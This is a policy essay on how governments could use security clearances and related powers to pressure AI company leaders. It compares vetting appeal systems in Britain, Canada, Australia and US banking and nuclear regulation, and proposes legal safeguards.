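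The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership of this "trusted partner" programme one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Membership closely resembles a clearance, because officials decide whom to trust with something sensitive. But clearance officials work from 13 published guidelines, and the administration has published nothing comparable for trusted partners. A bank left off the list may not know whether it failed a security check or annoyed somebody. Either way, the AI company loses a customer and may have no decision to challenge.

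### The demand that Intel's chief executive resign

On 7 August 2025 Trump posted that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. Tan had invested in many Chinese technology firms. Cadence, a chip-design software company he used to run, had just pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Senator Tom Cotton had already asked Intel's board about both matters. Those were fair questions to ask about the head of a company that makes chips for the military.

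Four days later Tan visited the White House, and Trump praised him. On 22 August the government announced that it would take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paid for with $8.9 billion it had already awarded the company. Tan kept his job. It would be strange for the government to buy shares in Intel under Tan if Trump had really thought him too compromised to run it. The timing suggests that the demand helped the government bargain, but Intel also needed money and political support.

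Trump had no legal power to remove Tan, so he didn't have to meet a legal test or follow a procedure. Intel's board could have ignored his post, as Microsoft's board apparently ignored his demand about Lisa Monaco the following month. But that was harder for Intel because the company was weak and waiting for government money.

### The tools side by side

| | Clearance | Supply chain designation | Export control | Approval of customers | Demand to resign |
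|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hit | A named person, and sometimes the employer | The company and contractors that use its products | The company and everyone using the model | The company and the customers left out | A named person |
| Legal test | Any doubt about whether the person can be trusted | A risk of sabotage or, under the 2018 act, of manipulation | A threat to national security or foreign policy | None published | None |
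| Required procedure | Reasons and a reply for a revocation; neither for loss of sponsorship | A written finding that milder measures won't do, and notice to Congress | A licence requirement, which can come by letter | None published | None |
| Speed | Same day | Seven days from threat to formal finding in Anthropic's case | Immediate | Unknown | Immediate |
| Visibility | Often none | High | High, because users lose the model | Low | High |
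| Court review | Very little, especially of motive | Full hearing, with deference on security | Narrow | Unclear | Only for coercion |
| Cost to the government | Usually small | Large, because it must replace the product | Large if agencies or allies need the model | Slower use of defensive tools | Small, unless markets react |

### What clearances add

The designation did far more damage to Anthropic than the loss of one person's clearance could have done. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. But the designation also seriously hurt the Pentagon, which gave its offices 180 days to remove a product whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

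An official can end one executive's access without giving up the company's product, which makes the threat more credible. The official also doesn't have to be very senior. Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic themselves, but a programme manager can decide that an executive no longer needs to attend the briefings.

Revoking a clearance also affects an individual directly. Hegseth attacked Amodei by name in his announcement, but the legal consequences fell on Anthropic, whose investors, staff and customers had the same interest in resisting as he did. When an executive loses a clearance, her interests and the board's may differ. The Intel demand also targeted an individual, but it had no legal force.

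Company-wide penalties also attract allies. At least a dozen outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. They could do so because the penalty was public. An executive who loses access because a department quietly drops her from a project is unlikely to get similar support, since few people would know about it.

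Judicial deference now separates clearances from the government's other powers over AI companies less than it did before September. The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Hegseth on security and ruled against Anthropic. But it also interpreted the statute, examined the Pentagon's reasons and decided the free speech claim, all within 200 days, so a company with a weak case under procurement law can at least expect a ruling. In Lee v. Garland, where Katsas also wrote the opinion, the court refused to consider a similar claim about a clearance, and Mark Zaid waited longer for temporary relief in his clearance case than Anthropic did for a decision.

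The objection is therefore right about public fights. A president who is willing to attack an AI company publicly gains little by also revoking its chief executive's clearance. Clearances matter more to an official who wants to influence one executive with little effort and no publicity, or who has no authority to use other powers.

### Where clearances are weak

Many AI companies do little classified work. The hypothetical company Ashdown would lose $24 million over two years by giving up its classified contracts, and about as much in one week if an export control order stopped all of its business. A leader who has never held a clearance has none to lose and can decline to apply for one.

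Losing a clearance also does not by itself change what a company does. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept a contract term. Revoking a clearance would have left Anthropic's restrictions in place, unless the threat frightened someone into dropping them. The other tools can produce results directly. Once the Pentagon has removed Claude, Anthropic's terms no longer limit the Pentagon's operations, and a withdrawn model is unavailable whether or not its developer cooperates.

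Officials can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining tools. Hegseth made two threats in one meeting, and Trump's orders against the law firms mixed clearance suspensions with threats to contracts. Suspending a clearance could serve as a first warning in a longer dispute, because an executive who saw what happened to Anthropic may guess what could come next.

### If leading an AI company required a clearance

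A law that required every AI chief executive to hold a clearance would remove most of these weaknesses. Officials could then pressure a leader whose company had no classified business, like the hypothetical Calder. Leaders could no longer protect themselves by declining to apply.

A clearance requirement would also let the government threaten a company's leader without giving up the company's product. In February 2026 Hegseth had to choose between tolerating Anthropic's restrictions and giving up Claude. Under a clearance requirement, he could have threatened Amodei's position while continuing to use Claude. If Amodei had lost his clearance, Anthropic's board would have had to find a new chief executive, and every candidate would have known why he left. Hegseth would not have had to show that milder measures were unavailable, or explain himself to Congress, unless the new law required it.

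The courts would probably help AI companies less than they do now. Anthropic got a ruling on whether the Pentagon had punished its speech. If officials removed its leader through an ordinary clearance review, the D.C. Circuit might refuse to consider whether they were punishing the company's speech, even though losing its leader could harm the company more than losing a contract.

The stock market would still restrain a president somewhat. Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia partly because the market was falling, and a president might hesitate to remove the head of another company on which so many investors depend. But that protects only the leaders of very large companies, and only from actual removal, because a private threat would not move the market.

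## How other vetting systems guard against abuse

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 despite a hearing with written charges, good lawyers and nearly four weeks of testimony. People who want to stop political revocations often propose a hearing as the safeguard.

In December 1953, Kenneth Nichols, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Oppenheimer a letter listing 24 charges. Of these, 23 concerned his communist associations and how he had dealt with them, and the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Some of the charges were serious. In 1943 he had waited months to report that a friend had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union, and he then lied to security officers about the details. But the commission already knew about the incident when it let him keep his clearance in 1947.

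Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an old opponent of Oppenheimer, picked the three members of the hearing panel. The panel voted 2–1 against Oppenheimer in May 1954, and the five commissioners, including Strauss, voted 4–1 against him on 29 June. His consultancy contract, the reason he held a clearance, expired the next day. If the commissioners had waited, the clearance would have lapsed without any finding against him. He had already lacked access for six months, so the vote protected no secrets, but it badly damaged his reputation.

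The hearing had several specific faults:

- Strauss chose the panel and the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer, Roger Robb, and then voted on the outcome himself.
- Panel members spent a week before the hearing reading FBI files with Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw those files.
- Robb received a clearance within days. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, applied late and never got one, so he had to leave the room when testimony became classified.
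- Robb questioned Oppenheimer from secret records of his wartime interviews, which the defence had not read.
- The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.
- Nichols sent the commissioners a recommendation that set aside the hydrogen bomb charge and relied heavily on Oppenheimer's truthfulness. The defence did not see it and could not answer it.

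The commission found "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Oppenheimer was wrongly stripped of security clearance, says US*, but it never alleged that he had revealed or mishandled secrets. One of its lawyers later concluded that "the system failed", according to the same article.

In 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision on his security clearance. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites both the rules broken in the case and later evidence of bias. Granholm did not reconsider whether he should have kept his clearance.

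Oppenheimer already had the right to cross-examine witnesses, so strengthening that right would have helped him little. He needed a panel that Strauss had not chosen and access to the material Robb had seen.

### Britain's appeals panel

Britain has had an independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel since 1997. It hears appeals from civil servants, police, members of the armed forces and contractors who have lost an internal appeal. A serving or retired senior judge normally sits with two lay members, according to Allan's *Triennial Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel*.

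The Security Vetting Appeals Panel's *Procedural Guidance Document* (2024) gives the person 28 days to register an appeal. Both sides then submit written cases before a private hearing. They may question each other only through the chair, and the appellant's lawyer may give advice but normally may not argue the case. An American contractor gets a stronger hearing than this. But the panel lets the department introduce new grounds at the hearing only in exceptional circumstances, a rule that would have helped Oppenheimer.

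The Security Vetting Appeals Panel considers the facts behind a decision separately from the risk. Its *SVAP The Role and Jurisdiction of the Panel* (2024) explains that the panel first asks whether reasonably credible evidence supports those facts. More serious allegations need stronger evidence. For example, if a department refuses someone clearance because her brother is a terrorist and she sees him often, it must show the panel material supporting both points.

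The department then judges whether those facts create an unacceptable risk. The panel will advise setting that judgement aside only if no reasonable official could have made it, or if the official considered something irrelevant or ignored something relevant.

This division deals fairly well with the American courts' worry that judges cannot predict who will leak, because a judge can assess whether a meeting took place without being a security expert. The test would catch an invented allegation, and probably also a revocation based only on a newspaper interview. It would do much less to protect an executive with a real but minor problem, such as a late report of a foreign investment. A hostile official could cite the investment and call the risk unacceptable without mentioning that the interview was the real reason.

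Allan counted 82 cases from 1998 to 2012. Appellants won 22 per cent and lost 63 per cent, and in the other 15 per cent the organisation looked at the case again or repeated the vetting. So departments had to reconsider more than a third of the cases. Only people who had lost an internal appeal and chose to continue reached the panel, so these figures don't show that a third of all British refusals are wrong.

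Baume (2019), in *2019 Tailored Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel*, counted 39 more cases between 2014 and 2019. The average wait for a hearing was seven and a half months, and the panel's report normally takes another four to six weeks. An executive would therefore wait about as long as the invented Helen Pruitt did under the Energy Department's timetable, and the British wait starts only after the internal appeal. The panel costs only about £76,000 a year, so expense is not a good reason to do without one.

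The panel can only advise. Allan found that departments almost always accept its recommendations, and found no evidence that doing so had harmed security. Baume defends the arrangement because he believes the organisation facing the risk should make the final decision. The arrangement works while departments respect the panel, but a minister determined to punish a critic could lawfully ignore its advice.

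The Security Vetting Appeals Panel's *Security Vetting Appeal Panel Terms of Reference* exclude job candidates and members of the intelligence agencies from using the panel. Allan notes that contractors of those agencies also go to a different tribunal, which hears each party separately and in private. In one case before it (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2023), a man had worked for a third party for many years with a lower clearance, and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, refused him its higher clearance without giving reasons. An AI executive whose main customer was an intelligence agency could face the same problem.

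### When officials clear someone against advice

An appeals panel also cannot correct a clearance that officials should have refused, because the person who received it will not appeal. On 28 January 2025 Britain's vetting service recommended that the Foreign Office refuse clearance to Peter Mandelson, the government's choice as ambassador to Washington. Foreign Office officials cleared him the next day, according to the parliamentary statement on Parallel Parliament (2026).

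They were entitled to do so because the vetting service's findings, which bind many departments, were only advice to the Foreign Office. *Robbins* (Brecknell, 2026) reports that Olly Robbins, formerly the Foreign Office's top official, denied that it had "overruled" the service and said it had made its own rigorous assessment. In a letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), the department called going against the advice "unusual but not exceptional", though it had no comprehensive figures on how often this happened.

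The case shows how an official could do Mandelson a favour, though it doesn't prove that anyone did. Beyond the Vote reports that in April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to depart from the vetting service's advice, and later extended the suspension to every department. This makes favours harder, but it also gives the service more power to exclude people. It isn't clear how a department should respond if the appeals panel recommends clearing someone the service wants to refuse.

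Sir Adrian Fulford, who chairs the appeals panel, is also leading the review meant to settle the system's future. The government had not published his report by 16 October 2026, when the chair of the inquiry behind the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) complained about the delay.

### Canada and Australia

Canada gives complainants a stronger investigator than the British panel, which cannot compel disclosure. Department of Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) requires a department to notify people within 10 days if it denies them a job, promotion or contract solely because they were refused a clearance. They then have 30 days to complain to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body of up to seven members. A single member can handle a case and can compel witnesses and documents as a superior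 court would.

A company may also complain if it lost a federal contract solely because someone was refused a clearance. This would matter to a firm like the hypothetical Brightwater, which gets no hearing under the American rule. But because of the word "solely", a department that gives a second reason for dropping the company may escape investigation. On its page *Do you want to challenge a decision to deny or revoke a security clearance*, NSIRA also tells complainants to attach the department's written notice, which someone excluded quietly will not have.

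NSIRA's findings do not bind the department either. In *Thomson v. Canada (Minister of Agriculture)* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 6–1 that a "recommendation" in the law was only advice. An agriculture official had refused to clear Robert Thomson for a job, and refused again after NSIRA's predecessor, the Security Intelligence Review Committee, recommended clearing him.

In the month of the ruling, a letter drafted for the head of the armed forces relied on Thomson to treat the revocation of another person's clearance as the commander's decision. The LGBT Purge Fund's *Suggested Draft Reply for the Chief of the Defence Staff* (2022) reproduces the letter. The director of Canada's intelligence service had also rejected a recommendation to restore an employee's clearance, in a case before the Federal Court of Canada. Canadian officials have used this freedom to decide, which British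 departments rarely do.

They do not always resist the committee's recommendations. After the committee recommended clearing Bhupinder Liddar, the minister responsible said in Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada's *Statement by the Deputy Prime Minister* (2005) that the case "validates the important role" the committee plays. The committee also sided with departments. It found the evidence against one complainant accurate and the refusal reasonable, according to NSIRA's *Denial of a Security Clearance*.

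Canada's success rate is hard to calculate. NSIRA's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 79 new complaints, of which 67 concerned the intelligence service, mostly over slow immigration checks. The other 12 covered everything else NSIRA investigates, including refused clearances. NSIRA also complains in the report that some institutions resist its right to see their information.

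Australia comes closer to a binding appeal, but for a narrower set of decisions. A person who receives an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, can usually challenge it before the Administrative Review Tribunal. The ASIO Act requires government bodies to treat the tribunal's findings as replacing any parts of the assessment that the tribunal rejects. Three members, led by a senior one, heard these cases in the tribunal's predecessor.

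Once a tribunal discards ASIO's assessment, the official deciding on the clearance can no longer rely on it, but may still find another reason to refuse. Many ordinary refusals, for example over debts, come from a vetting agency in the defence department rather than from ASIO, and follow a different review route. The tribunal would therefore be much more useful to someone whom ASIO had wrongly called a security threat than to someone whom the vetting agency had called unreliable.

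### Handling secret evidence

All these bodies sometimes have to judge a case that the person cannot fully see.

| System | What the person learns | Who tests the secret evidence |
|---|---|---|
| British panel | The open case and, where possible, a short summary called a gist | The panel, sometimes with a special advocate |
| Canadian review agency | A summary that officials have checked for security | An agency member with power to compel evidence |
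| Australian tribunal | Whatever a minister's secrecy certificate leaves open | The tribunal; the person's lawyer may stay only if the minister agrees |
| American contractor hearing | A summary of certain withheld evidence | The department head, who must personally make any adverse decision |

The chair of the British panel reviews the department's reasons for secrecy item by item and can press it to release more. If the department refuses without a good reason, the panel can take that into account in its recommendations. The chair then decides whether to offer the appellant a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who argues for the appellant in the closed part of the case. The appellant at least has someone checking whether officials have labelled material secret because it is embarrassing.

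Canada's former Security Intelligence Review Committee gave a similar job to its own senior counsel. When complainants had to leave the room, the counsel cross-examined witnesses on their behalf and could give them a summary afterwards, according to the committee's *Making a Complaint*. Because the counsel worked for the committee, a complainant might reasonably have wanted a lawyer more firmly on their side.

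Special advocates are seriously handicapped because, once they have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they are helping. Suppose an informant claims that an executive met a Chinese intelligence officer at a hotel in Singapore. The executive may have a boarding pass proving that she was in Toronto that night, but the advocate can't ask her for it without revealing the allegation. A gist that gave only the date might solve the problem, if the date alone would not identify the informant.

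British judges have allowed secret evidence in clearance cases, even though it puts the claimant at a disadvantage. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin during a terrorism investigation. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an employment tribunal could hear secret evidence in his discrimination claim without telling him the gist of it. The judges noted that he stood to lose a job, not his liberty. They would probably rule the same way if an executive challenged the loss of a clearance.

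### Removing and approving bank executives

American bank regulators can do something that no clearance official can do directly, which is to order a chief executive out of a private company. The statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), makes them prove more than doubt about the person. A regulator must find all of the following:

1. The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty.
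2. As a result, the bank suffered or will probably suffer loss or other damage, depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained a benefit.
3. The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The regulator must serve the banker with a written notice setting out the facts. The hearing normally begins 30 to 60 days later before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the regulator. The regulator's leaders must decide within 90 days of the end of the case and must publish findings of fact. A banker who loses has 30 days to petition a federal appeals court, which reviews whether substantial evidence supports the findings and whether the regulator applied the law correctly.

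Most of the 2025 revocations would have failed the first step of this procedure, because officials alleged no particular misconduct by most of the people named. The procedure also limits the use of old grievances as a pretext. A regulator annoyed by a banker's politics can still look for a real violation, but must connect it to harm or gain and then to dishonesty or disregard for safety.

Court review can be meaningful but slow. In 2013 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, began proceedings to remove Harry Calcutt, who had run a bank in Michigan. The FDIC banned him from banking in 2020. An appeals court found that the agency had misapplied the rule on harm but upheld the ban anyway. In 2023, a decade after the proceedings began, the Supreme Court sent the case back for the agency to reconsider under the correct rule.

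Most bankers facing removal accept a ban by consent rather than contest it. The agencies publish their orders but apparently not the share of contested cases that bankers win. The statute also does not guard against informal pressure. An examiner can tell a board that its next inspection would go better under a new chief executive, and the board may replace the current one without waiting for a formal notice.

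Britain requires a regulator to approve senior bank managers before they take the job. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the bank applies, and the regulator must be satisfied that the candidate is a "fit and proper person". The main tests are honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. A regulator that intends to refuse must issue a warning notice with reasons and consider any reply. After a formal refusal, the candidate or the bank can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. If the tribunal disagrees with the refusal, it doesn't approve the candidate itself but sends the case back with findings that the regulator must follow.

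The tribunal also hears challenges to bans on people already in the industry. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two main regulators, banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, from senior posts over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. Staley and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both had trouble over what they had disclosed about a personal relationship, but only Staley got specific allegations, a public hearing and a reasoned judgment.

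Advance approval can keep out a dishonest manager before any harm occurs, which the American removal power ordinarily cannot. It is also easier to abuse, because the bank has to satisfy the regulator about a person who may have done nothing wrong, and "reputation" can be interpreted broadly. If a bank hears informally that approval is unlikely, it can withdraw the application and propose someone else. The candidate then has no refusal to challenge, much like an executive whose sponsor quietly drops her. The United States uses advance approval more sparingly, mainly for banks in financial trouble. Regulators can reject those banks' new senior executives on grounds of competence, experience, character or integrity.

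### Screening staff at nuclear plants

At American nuclear power plants, the operator decides who is trustworthy enough to enter the sensitive areas alone, but the government writes the standards, in 10 CFR 73.56. The operator must verify a worker's identity, employment, credit history, character and reputation. It must arrange an FBI criminal records check and a psychological assessment, and train supervisors to notice worrying behaviour. The rule also covers people whose remote electronic access could affect safety or security.

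Whether a person needs the screening depends on what they can reach. A chief executive who never enters the protected area alone and cannot operate its systems remotely may not need it. The screening therefore protects a reactor fairly well but is of little use for removing a company's leader.

An operator that denies access must tell the worker why, accept further information and provide an impartial, independent internal review. The worker has no access during the review. Unionised staff may also be able to take a denial to arbitration. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Exelon and an electrical workers' union that the regulations do not stop labour arbitrators from reviewing denials. Executives seldom belong to a union. Since each operator runs its own reviews, there seems to be no national figure for how often workers win.

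The nuclear plant's operator decides who gets access, so a minister could not directly cancel a worker's access on a whim. But the operator needs a government licence to run the plant, which gives it reason to cooperate if an official hints that an employee is unwelcome. It may also want to exclude a troublemaker for its own reasons. Federal law lets nuclear workers complain to the Labor Department about retaliation for raising safety concerns, but this does not help someone in trouble for an unrelated political opinion. Operators also share access records, so a denial at one plant can hurt a worker's chances of getting access at another.

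When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides on clearances itself, it uses a more formal procedure with notice, a hearing examiner and a review panel. Britain relies less on operators, because its Office for Nuclear Regulation makes the vetting decisions for civil nuclear staff. Those staff can therefore appeal to the British appeals panel, though Baume found that only one of the 39 cases came from that office.

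### The objection from secrecy and urgency

Security officials have good reasons to doubt that a bank regulator's procedure could work for clearances. A spy can copy a set of files in an afternoon. Telling suspects what the government knows may expose the informant who reported them, and a public hearing would increase that risk. Bank regulators, by contrast, mostly work from loan records and emails that the accused has already seen.

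Bank law already allows for urgency, so that is the weaker half of this objection. A regulator that thinks a bank or its depositors need protection can suspend an executive immediately, and the executive has 10 days to ask a court to lift the suspension. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a similar power, holding that an indicted bank president could be suspended without a prior hearing if he got a prompt one afterwards. The risk of espionage may also justify suspending a clearance before a hearing, but it doesn't justify delaying the hearing indefinitely.

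Secret evidence is a harder problem, but Allan found that sensitive national security issues lay behind only a minority of the British refusals that reached the panel. The proportion was higher when officials withdrew an existing clearance. Other cases concerned convictions, debts, behaviour or false answers, which officials can usually discuss openly with the person. One department told Allan that a typical case with closed hearings and special advocates cost it about £25,000. That is a small sum compared with a large AI contract, but a special advocate still cannot ask the executive about the secret evidence.

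The better argument against copying the bank statute is that the statute requires misconduct. An executive whose parents live under a hostile government may be honest and careful but still open to blackmail. Officials could reasonably deny her access to certain secrets, but they could not remove her under the bank test because she has done nothing wrong. That test suits decisions to end someone's career in an industry. The British panel's approach is better for deciding access to secrets, because it requires officials to support their factual claims and then lets them judge the danger.

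## Protections a vetting system for AI leaders would need

Trump and his officials could use clearances as punishment partly because a decision about access to secrets also hurt people's careers, colleagues and employers. A vetting system for AI leaders should limit that damage and make the decision itself fairer. A regulation or executive order could set many of the necessary rules, but a later president could revoke it, so the most important rules need an act of Congress.

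### Access to secrets or the job itself

Legislators would first have to decide what a leader who fails vetting should lose. There is a serious case for removing the leader from the job, because a chief executive controlled by a foreign intelligence service could weaken the company's defences, hire an accomplice or hand over a model's weights without a clearance.

Congress could require the head of every frontier AI company to hold a clearance. Investigators, guidelines and continuous vetting already exist, so this system could start quickly. But adjudicators must resolve any doubt against the applicant. That rule is sensible when a mistaken denial only keeps someone out of a few briefings, but it would be harsh if the denial also forced a founder out of the company. With narrow exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance, so the law would also disqualify foreign founders who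 had done nothing wrong.

A separate fitness test would let Congress write a standard for the job itself. Removal for proven misconduct, as in American banking law, is safer than advance approval, which Britain uses for senior bankers and which would give officials a say in every succession. The grounds could be knowingly helping a foreign intelligence service or military to obtain protected models, deliberately hiding a relationship with someone the leader knew worked for either, and deliberately disabling legally required security controls. The government would have to prove its case to a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than in most civil cases.

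Congress could also restrict what anyone at the company may do with sensitive information, without setting conditions on who may be chief executive. Two people would have to approve any copying of a model's weights, and nobody could relax that rule without the agreement of a board committee. Because officials would not judge anyone's character, they would have little to use against a particular critic. The weakness is that a chief executive can promote or dismiss the two approvers.

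| | Clearance requirement | Removal for misconduct | Information restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | A doubt about the person | Serious misconduct, in court | Nothing about the person |
| What the leader loses | Access and the job | The job | The power to move sensitive material alone |
| Danger it handles best | Hidden ties and blackmail | Proven betrayal | Theft of model weights |
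| Danger it misses | Theft by a leader who passed | An honest leader under foreign pressure | Misuse of ordinary authority |
| Easiest abuse | Ending a critic's clearance | Searching for an old violation | Inspecting one company more harshly |

A combination of information restrictions and a narrow removal test would probably work best. The restrictions would protect the models every day, whoever was in charge, and the test would provide a way to remove the rare leader who had betrayed the company. Clearances would go back to controlling access to government secrets.

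Companies with classified contracts would not yet have that separation, because the industrial security rule requires their most senior manager to hold a clearance. The rule should let an uncleared chief executive stay if a cleared deputy has the final say over the budget, staff and conduct of classified work. The government already accepts a similar arrangement from foreign-owned contractors, which can keep a facility clearance by putting cleared American directors in charge of security. The defence secretary could change the rule without Congress, though a later secretary could reverse the change.

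The change would greatly weaken a threat against Brightwater, the hypothetical company that depends on classified contracts. At present, Brightwater would give in to a $10 million demand if the chance that officials would act were above 2.4 per cent. If it could keep its leader and hand the classified work to a deputy after a month's disruption, it would lose $40 million, and the threshold would rise to 25 per cent. Calder, which has no classified work, would lose nothing.

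### Written grounds and individual findings

The law should make the 13 published guidelines the only grounds for refusing or revoking a clearance. It should also forbid officials from counting lawful speech, party membership, donations, lawsuits or choice of clients against anyone, because the guidelines lack this protection.

Executives also need protection when they refuse a government contract. Because the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as separate from its views, a rule that protected only political opinions might not cover a chief executive who refused to sell models for a weapons programme. Officials could still act on misconduct revealed through speech. For example, they could punish an executive for disclosing classified figures in a newspaper article, but not for the article's argument.

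To prevent group punishments like those of 2025, the vetting system should require adjudicators to record each person's conduct, the guideline it falls under, the evidence for it, and why a condition such as extra monitoring would not be enough. The Director of National Intelligence could add this requirement to the guidelines, but only Congress could try to impose it on a president.

Requiring a separate finding for each person would have protected Chris Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, because officials would have needed evidence of each colleague's own conduct. Congress should also bar officials from using a leader's loss of access as a reason to cut the company's contracts, as long as a cleared deputy is running the classified work.

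### Notice and an independent decision

Mark Zaid and many of the people on Gabbard's August list lost their clearances without learning what they had supposedly done. A leader should get written reasons within five days of losing access, including a summary specific enough to answer, such as "unreported meetings with a foreign official in Singapore last spring" rather than "foreign influence concerns."

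Where officials must keep the details secret, a security-cleared advocate should argue for the leader. The rules could avoid the silence imposed on British special advocates by letting the advocate ask the leader broad questions once a panel member has approved the wording. An advocate who needed to know where an executive was on a particular night could ask for her travel records for the whole year without revealing the date.

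Nobody who starts a case should choose the people who decide it, as Lewis Strauss did when he picked the panel that judged J. Robert Oppenheimer. Congress could create a standing list of retired judges and former security officials and have three of them drawn by lot for each case. The Chief Justice could appoint the people on the list, as he already chooses the judges who approve foreign intelligence surveillance. The administration would probably challenge that arrangement in court.

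The panel's findings of fact should bind the agency. The agency head would then judge whether those facts made the person too great a risk, but would have to sign a written explanation if they rejected the panel's advice. This would stop officials from inventing a foreign meeting, but they could still exaggerate the danger of a real one.

### Limits on suspension and quiet exclusion

Officials should be able to suspend access the same day they learn of a danger. One panel member would check within 14 days that the officials had reasonable grounds, and the full panel would decide within 90. The panel, but not the agency, could extend that deadline once by 60 days, so the longest case would take 150 days, about half the 295 that the Energy Department's timetable allows. If officials missed the final deadline, the suspension would end unless a judge found probable cause to suspect espionage.

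Hostile officials would have good reason to switch to quieter methods, such as withdrawing sponsorship or delaying a decision. If a department withdraws sponsorship from a company's leader while the contract continues, the law should treat the withdrawal as a suspension unless the department gives a business reason that would apply to anyone in the post. An applicant who has waited twice the usual time should be able to ask the panel to set a deadline.

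A president could create most of these rights by amending the two executive orders on clearances. Giving chief executives faster hearings than their engineers would be hard to justify, since engineers can lose their jobs too. The best argument for it is that suspending a leader can disrupt a whole company, but a fair system would eventually give everyone the same deadlines.

### What judges should decide

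Congress should expressly let judges review officials' motives as well as the procedure they followed. If an executive showed that protected speech contributed to the decision, the agency would have to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress should leave out the whistleblower law's "utmost deference" to the agency because that standard would make it too easy for officials to win.

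The judge could read secret evidence in private. If the executive won, the judge would send the case to a new panel and protect the executive's job and the company's contracts in the meantime. The judge would not order anyone to hand over secrets.

A recent ruling makes this idea slightly easier to defend. The Seventh Circuit called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit" on review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The court could therefore hear the case, even though it ruled for the department. Congress would be telling judges which questions to answer in cases they can already hear.

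### Reports to Congress

Appeals will rarely expose a private threat, and someone who receives a clearance as a favour has no reason to appeal. Agencies should therefore give the congressional intelligence committees a yearly list of every refusal, suspension, revocation and withdrawal of sponsorship affecting an AI company's leaders, with the reason, the time taken and the outcome. The list should also include clearances that officials granted against their own staff's advice, as the British Foreign Office did for Peter Mandelson.

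Security staff should also have to record any approach from the White House or a political appointee about a named person's clearance, and send the record to the committees within a week. Section 608 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 is a precedent for this kind of case-by-case notice. It would require an intelligence agency's general counsel to notify the committees when the agency refers a current or former employee for prosecution, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

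So few AI leaders hold clearances that public statistics about them could identify individuals. The public version of the statistics could group these leaders with senior managers at all cleared contractors. The small numbers would also make patterns hard to interpret. If three critics waited 300 days and three supporters waited 90, committee staff would need the files to rule out chance.

### Bills before Congress

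The Integrity in Security Clearance Determinations Act, S. 1959, would provide several of these protections. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, first introduced it in 2019 and reintroduced it in June 2025, according to *Warner & Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Transparent Standards* (2025), from Warner's office. ClearanceJobs notes that the guidelines the bill relies on currently have no basis in statute.

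The U.S. Senate bill would forbid agency heads to retaliate for "political activities or beliefs" when deciding on a clearance. Agencies could use only the published procedures, though agency heads would keep their existing powers to cut off access. A president could rewrite the procedures, but would have to publish any change 30 days before it took effect. Agencies would have to publish their appeal decisions with personal details removed, and could pay up to $300,000 to someone who had wrongly lost a clearance.

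The appeals would be much less independent than the ban suggests. The agency head would choose the first panel from the agency's employees. The Director of National Intelligence would choose the second and could personally overturn its decision. A person who waited until each deadline to act would get a final answer after 480 days if her reviews took the average time the bill allows. If the second panel ruled for her, she would get only a new appeal at the agency.

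The bill also has important gaps for AI leaders. Its appeals process covers refusals and revocations, but not suspensions or findings that someone no longer needs access. The process is mainly for people who work for the government, and contractors' staff would keep their existing procedure. The bill does not mention court review. It would therefore ban political retaliation against an AI chief executive without giving that person a new way to enforce the ban.

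A House bill would help contractors more directly. Dave Min and Ted Lieu, both California Democrats, introduced the SECURE Act, H.R. 4237, to protect people outside government from politically motivated revocations, according to *Reps. Dave Min, Ted Lieu Introduce Legislation to Expand Due Process Protections* (Rep. Dave Min's office, 2025). The bill would give all individuals the procedural rights that the clearance statute gives executive branch employees, according to congress.wiki. It would also require yearly public reports on why agencies refused or revoked clearances and what happened on appeal.

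Senator Chris Murphy and ten other Democrats introduced the much broader No Political Enemies Act, S. 3646, in January 2026. GovInfo's *No Political Enemies Act* (2026) states that the bill's purpose is to stop the government from "attacking individuals and organizations for their political speech or participation".

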